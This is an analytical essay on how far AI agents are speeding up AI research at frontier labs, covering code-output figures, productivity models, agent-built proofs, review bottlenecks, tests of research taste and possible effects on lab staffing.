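*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, Anthropic's engineers merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

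Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. In Kwa's simplest model, output is

code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is a half and AI helps with nothing except code, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

One might object that code is useless without the thinking that goes with it, so that eight times the code could be worth very little. Kwa's answer is that researchers choose how to spend their time. If code and other work were strong complements, researchers would need little extra code and would code for fewer hours. They could then produce eight times as much only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously faster, and in that case they would have gained a lot of time for everything else. The total gain is therefore similar whatever one assumes:

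| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the eightfold increase in code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimated productivity gain drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is inflated by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, the productivity gain is only about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain in productivity, but Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks the true increase in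 useful code could be closer to 2.5 times than eight. On Kwa's formula, that would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion from a single metric.

Surveys give a similar range. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated that they produced four times as much output with AI (the median answer), which the company thinks was somewhat too high. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big labs, and their median estimates were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

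A two- to threefold gain for each researcher is large, but it doesn't by itself favour elite researchers. If agents multiply everyone's output by 2.5, a researcher who was three times as productive as a colleague still is. The eightfold increase is also an average over everyone at Anthropic who writes code, and Anthropic has thousands of employees.

The gains probably differ between jobs. Suppose code output rises eightfold for everyone and nothing else changes. By Kwa's formula, someone who used to spend 80% of the time coding gets 5.3 times as much done, while someone who spent 20% gets only 1.5 times as much done. Agents therefore help engineers more than they help people who mostly decide what to try. A lab could get the same engineering from a fifth of the engineers, and good decisions about what to build would become scarcer than engineering. This is a better argument for the elite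 view than the eightfold figure. But a lab with plenty of unfinished engineering, as most seem to have, might keep all its engineers and get five times as much from them.

Compute limits the effect on the lab as a whole. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress depends on researcher speed to the power 0.55, with compute accounting for the rest. Making each researcher 2.83 times as fast then makes the lab only 1.77 times as fast. This fits an April 2026 statement from Anthropic, quoted by Kwa, that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace and that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

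### Where agents already outdo researchers

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison with a person working on the same code is fair.

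Agents have also run a more open-ended project. Anthropic asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, then scored each attempt by how much of that gap it closed. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week. A group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, a kind of failure that labs try to catch by scaling up in steps.

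The agents did much worse on a problem that people had already worked on for a long time. METR had several models try to improve the record-holding code in the public contest where researchers had introduced Muon. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It calculated that a lab could spend between nothing and $3,000 on agents, depending on the model, before the same money would achieve more if spent on people. Even the best agents were therefore the better use of money only for improvements of up to about 1.2%. The two oldest models made no real improvement and had treated random variation as progress.

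The apple-picking model predicts this for agents that can reach only some of the remaining improvements. But METR tested agents working alone, with a setup it considers inefficient, and labs have since released stronger models. A researcher who directs agents may do better than the researcher or the agents could alone.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

A striking example of a few people directing many agents comes from mathematics. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians had long wanted a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line. Anthropic's agents wrote one in August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, credits a researcher and dozens of agents with finishing it in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says a small team started the project, but agrees that people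 contributed very little once it was running. They sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics or code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code. It is an extreme case of Kremer's chain, in which every link has to hold. If agents got each theorem right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked their work, the chance of a flawless proof would be less than one in a trillion. They succeeded because Lean, the language they used, rejects any step that doesn't follow, so they could try again after a mistake. The agents also checked most statements for truth before trying to prove them, since Lean doesn't test whether a lemma is worth having.

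Few tasks in a frontier lab come with such a checker. A lab may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to learn whether a change helps a large model, and it can't simply try again after every failure. So the proof shows that one or two people can direct an enormous amount of work when checking is cheap and reliable, but it is weaker evidence about model design. Even in mathematics, someone still has to tidy up the code before Mathlib, the main public library of such proofs, would accept it.

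The agents also needed coordination. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records how statements depend on each other and which ones are ready to work on. Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed it, so the one researcher was relying on other people's work on coordination.

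Agents may be able to take over this role too. In a second run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. Anthropic made one agent the lead and told it to divide the work among the other 999. They had a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. But they also started with 60 statements to prove, a sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the hardest planning was already done. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle as peers with no clear hierarchy. Software engineers and researchers seem to have the same trouble, and labs will need to coordinate large groups of either people or agents.

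### Who checks the work?

When agents write code faster than people can review it, review becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic says this has already happened, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Agents can also help with review. Anthropic looked back at past failures of the Claude website and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

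Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress there, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

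The two statements may both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to a lab's work without making the whole lab much faster. They also had different purposes. A large acceleration would have been alarming in the October report, which assessed the risks of automated research, but it sounds like good news in an interview about the company's progress. Neither statement shows how many people the lab needs, because "steering" could mean writing one sentence or spending a week on a design, and one person might steer hundreds of changes.

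AI can give a team more output than it can judge. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four applied AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with any AI tools they liked. Silent observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. People may have checked those results privately, or the observers may have missed the checks. But all three teams complained that they couldn't absorb what the AI produced, and two of them admitted they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

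Team members also lost their shared understanding of the work. Each person worked separately with an AI, and somebody then had to combine the results. One participant wrote that AI was a multiplier "for personal work, not team work". One team got a summary full of unexplained acronyms. Another decided after half an hour to design its experiment without AI, because a mistake at that stage would be impossible to fix later. When asked what they would change, participants said they wanted to work through the stages together, one after another. Nobody asked for a better model.

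The sprint had only three teams and no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused these problems. Four people without AI might also have skipped the checking if they had only 100 minutes to write a paper. An automated system produced a complete draft in the time that was left, but nobody scored its draft or the teams' papers for quality.

If each member of a team of five produces one result a day and has to read everyone else's, each person reads four results a day. If agents raise output eightfold, each person reads 32, as many as in a team of 33 people without agents. Agents thus cause the coordination problems that Brooks described in much smaller teams, which favours small teams for work that everyone has to understand. This argument applies whether or not the members are stars, although people who can quickly spot a bad result will cope better. The conclusion reverses when each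 result needs only one competent reader, because twice as many reviewers can then handle twice as much output, which gives a lab good reason to employ more of them.

Experiments outside AI research also suggest that individuals benefit from AI more easily than teams do. In a 2025 field trial, Procter & Gamble employees worked on innovation tasks alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee note that individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Halving teams on this evidence would be sensible only if a second person adds little once both have AI and the task needs no knowledge that only the second person has. For example, a researcher with an agent may match two researchers at drafting ideas but still not know why a cluster keeps failing.

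How a team uses AI matters too. Sankaran and Banerjee describe an experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of Gap, the clothing company. Some pairs talked through a task aloud and then asked an AI to write the document from the transcript. These pairs were much less likely to finish a document, and their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale. Differences in timing and in who dropped out may explain part of this, but the experiment is still a reason not to assume that a team with AI will always do better than one without it.

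### Can models learn research taste?

So far, agents have mostly taken over execution, while people still decide what is worth doing. If that lasts, research taste will become more valuable, but the premium on star researchers could fall if models acquire taste as well.

Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen a bad next step. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another model, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

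A model like this could help a researcher who often chooses badly, though it can't replace one who usually chooses well. If it also objects at the right times, it will prevent more mistakes by an average researcher than by an excellent one, and the gap between them will narrow. That would make competent researchers better value for a lab long before any model had better taste than the best researchers.

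The test by Baig and colleagues is harder because models must compare whole research proposals. They used scores from ten AI safety researchers and kept 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did little reasoning, so the judgement seems to require a lot of reasoning.

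Some of the failures look easy to fix. Models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on 18 such pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some models' judgments also changed considerably when the two proposals were swapped. The standard is also doubtful, because a model loses points whenever it disagrees with the experts. A model with better taste than the experts would score lower than one that imitated them.

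An earlier test avoided relying on expert opinion by asking models to predict which of 38 papers on reinforcement learning would collect citations fastest. Leading models of late 2025 did poorly. Nobody checked whether people could do better, and citations are a bad measure of what helps a lab.

Models judge ideas better when the results can be measured. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Taste may therefore consist of several skills, and models may have some but not others. A lab can give a model thousands of past pre-training experiments with known results to learn from, but it has no such record for deciding whether to pursue a new kind of model, because that choice comes up only every few years.

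Epoch AI's list of research tasks divides those that involve taste especially finely. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The top levels matter most for staffing. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the result. Even at level 4, a lab still needs someone who can tell a good result from a bad one. A brilliant theorist who has never operated a cluster may approve an agent's decision to restart a failing training run from the wrong point.

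The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it describes as quite subjective. They also can't show whether people will keep the knowledge that level 4 requires. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Not coding may do little harm to someone with ten years of experience, but Alec Radford seems to have got much of his insight from collecting and examining data himself. If agents do all such work for new researchers, a lab may find it hard to train them to have taste.

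### Three possible outcomes

The effect on hiring depends on which jobs people keep:

| Outcome | What would cause it | What one would see |
|---|---|---|
| Stars with agents | Agents execute reliably, but people choose better experiments. | Labs employ fewer researchers and engineers while progress continues. Star pay rises further above engineers' pay. A lab of 50 people with enough compute builds a leading model. |
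| Mixed teams with agents | Agents write most of the code, but people have to check it, run the systems and agree on what goes into the model. | Technical staff numbers hold steady or grow. People spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Labs compete for infrastructure engineers and managers as well as researchers. |
| Stars replaced as well | Models choose experiments as well as the best people do. | Labs let models decide how to use most research compute. Star pay falls. Labs with similar models and chips make similar progress, whoever works there. |

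Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track several of these things, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time and the share of the research budget spent on computers instead of people. No single one would be enough to tell the outcomes apart. For example, staff numbers could fall in both the first outcome and the third, and only the pay and influence of the remaining researchers would distinguish them. A growing share of spending on compute would fit all three.

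As far as outsiders can see, frontier labs in late 2026 look more like mixed teams than small groups of elite researchers. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept hiring. Meta's agents did too little to replace all the staff it had considered laying off. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes groups of people setting the strategy while Claude carries it out, although Anthropic was also promoting a product for such groups.

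Staff numbers are a slow signal, however. A lab in a race may keep all its staff and use agents to do more, even if a much smaller team could have matched its earlier pace. Discovery Loop, which has 43 people and automated improvement loops, is a more direct test of the first outcome, stars with agents. If it releases a model close to the best ones without growing much, that will be better evidence for this outcome than any count of merged code.

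The third outcome may arrive at different times in different parts of a lab. Models could soon choose most small pre-training experiments, where results come back within a day and a number shows which version was better. People may keep deciding for much longer which large run should get months of the lab's compute. In between, the best researchers could become more valuable for a while, because each decision they make directs more work, and then suddenly lose that advantage when a model can make those decisions as well as they do.
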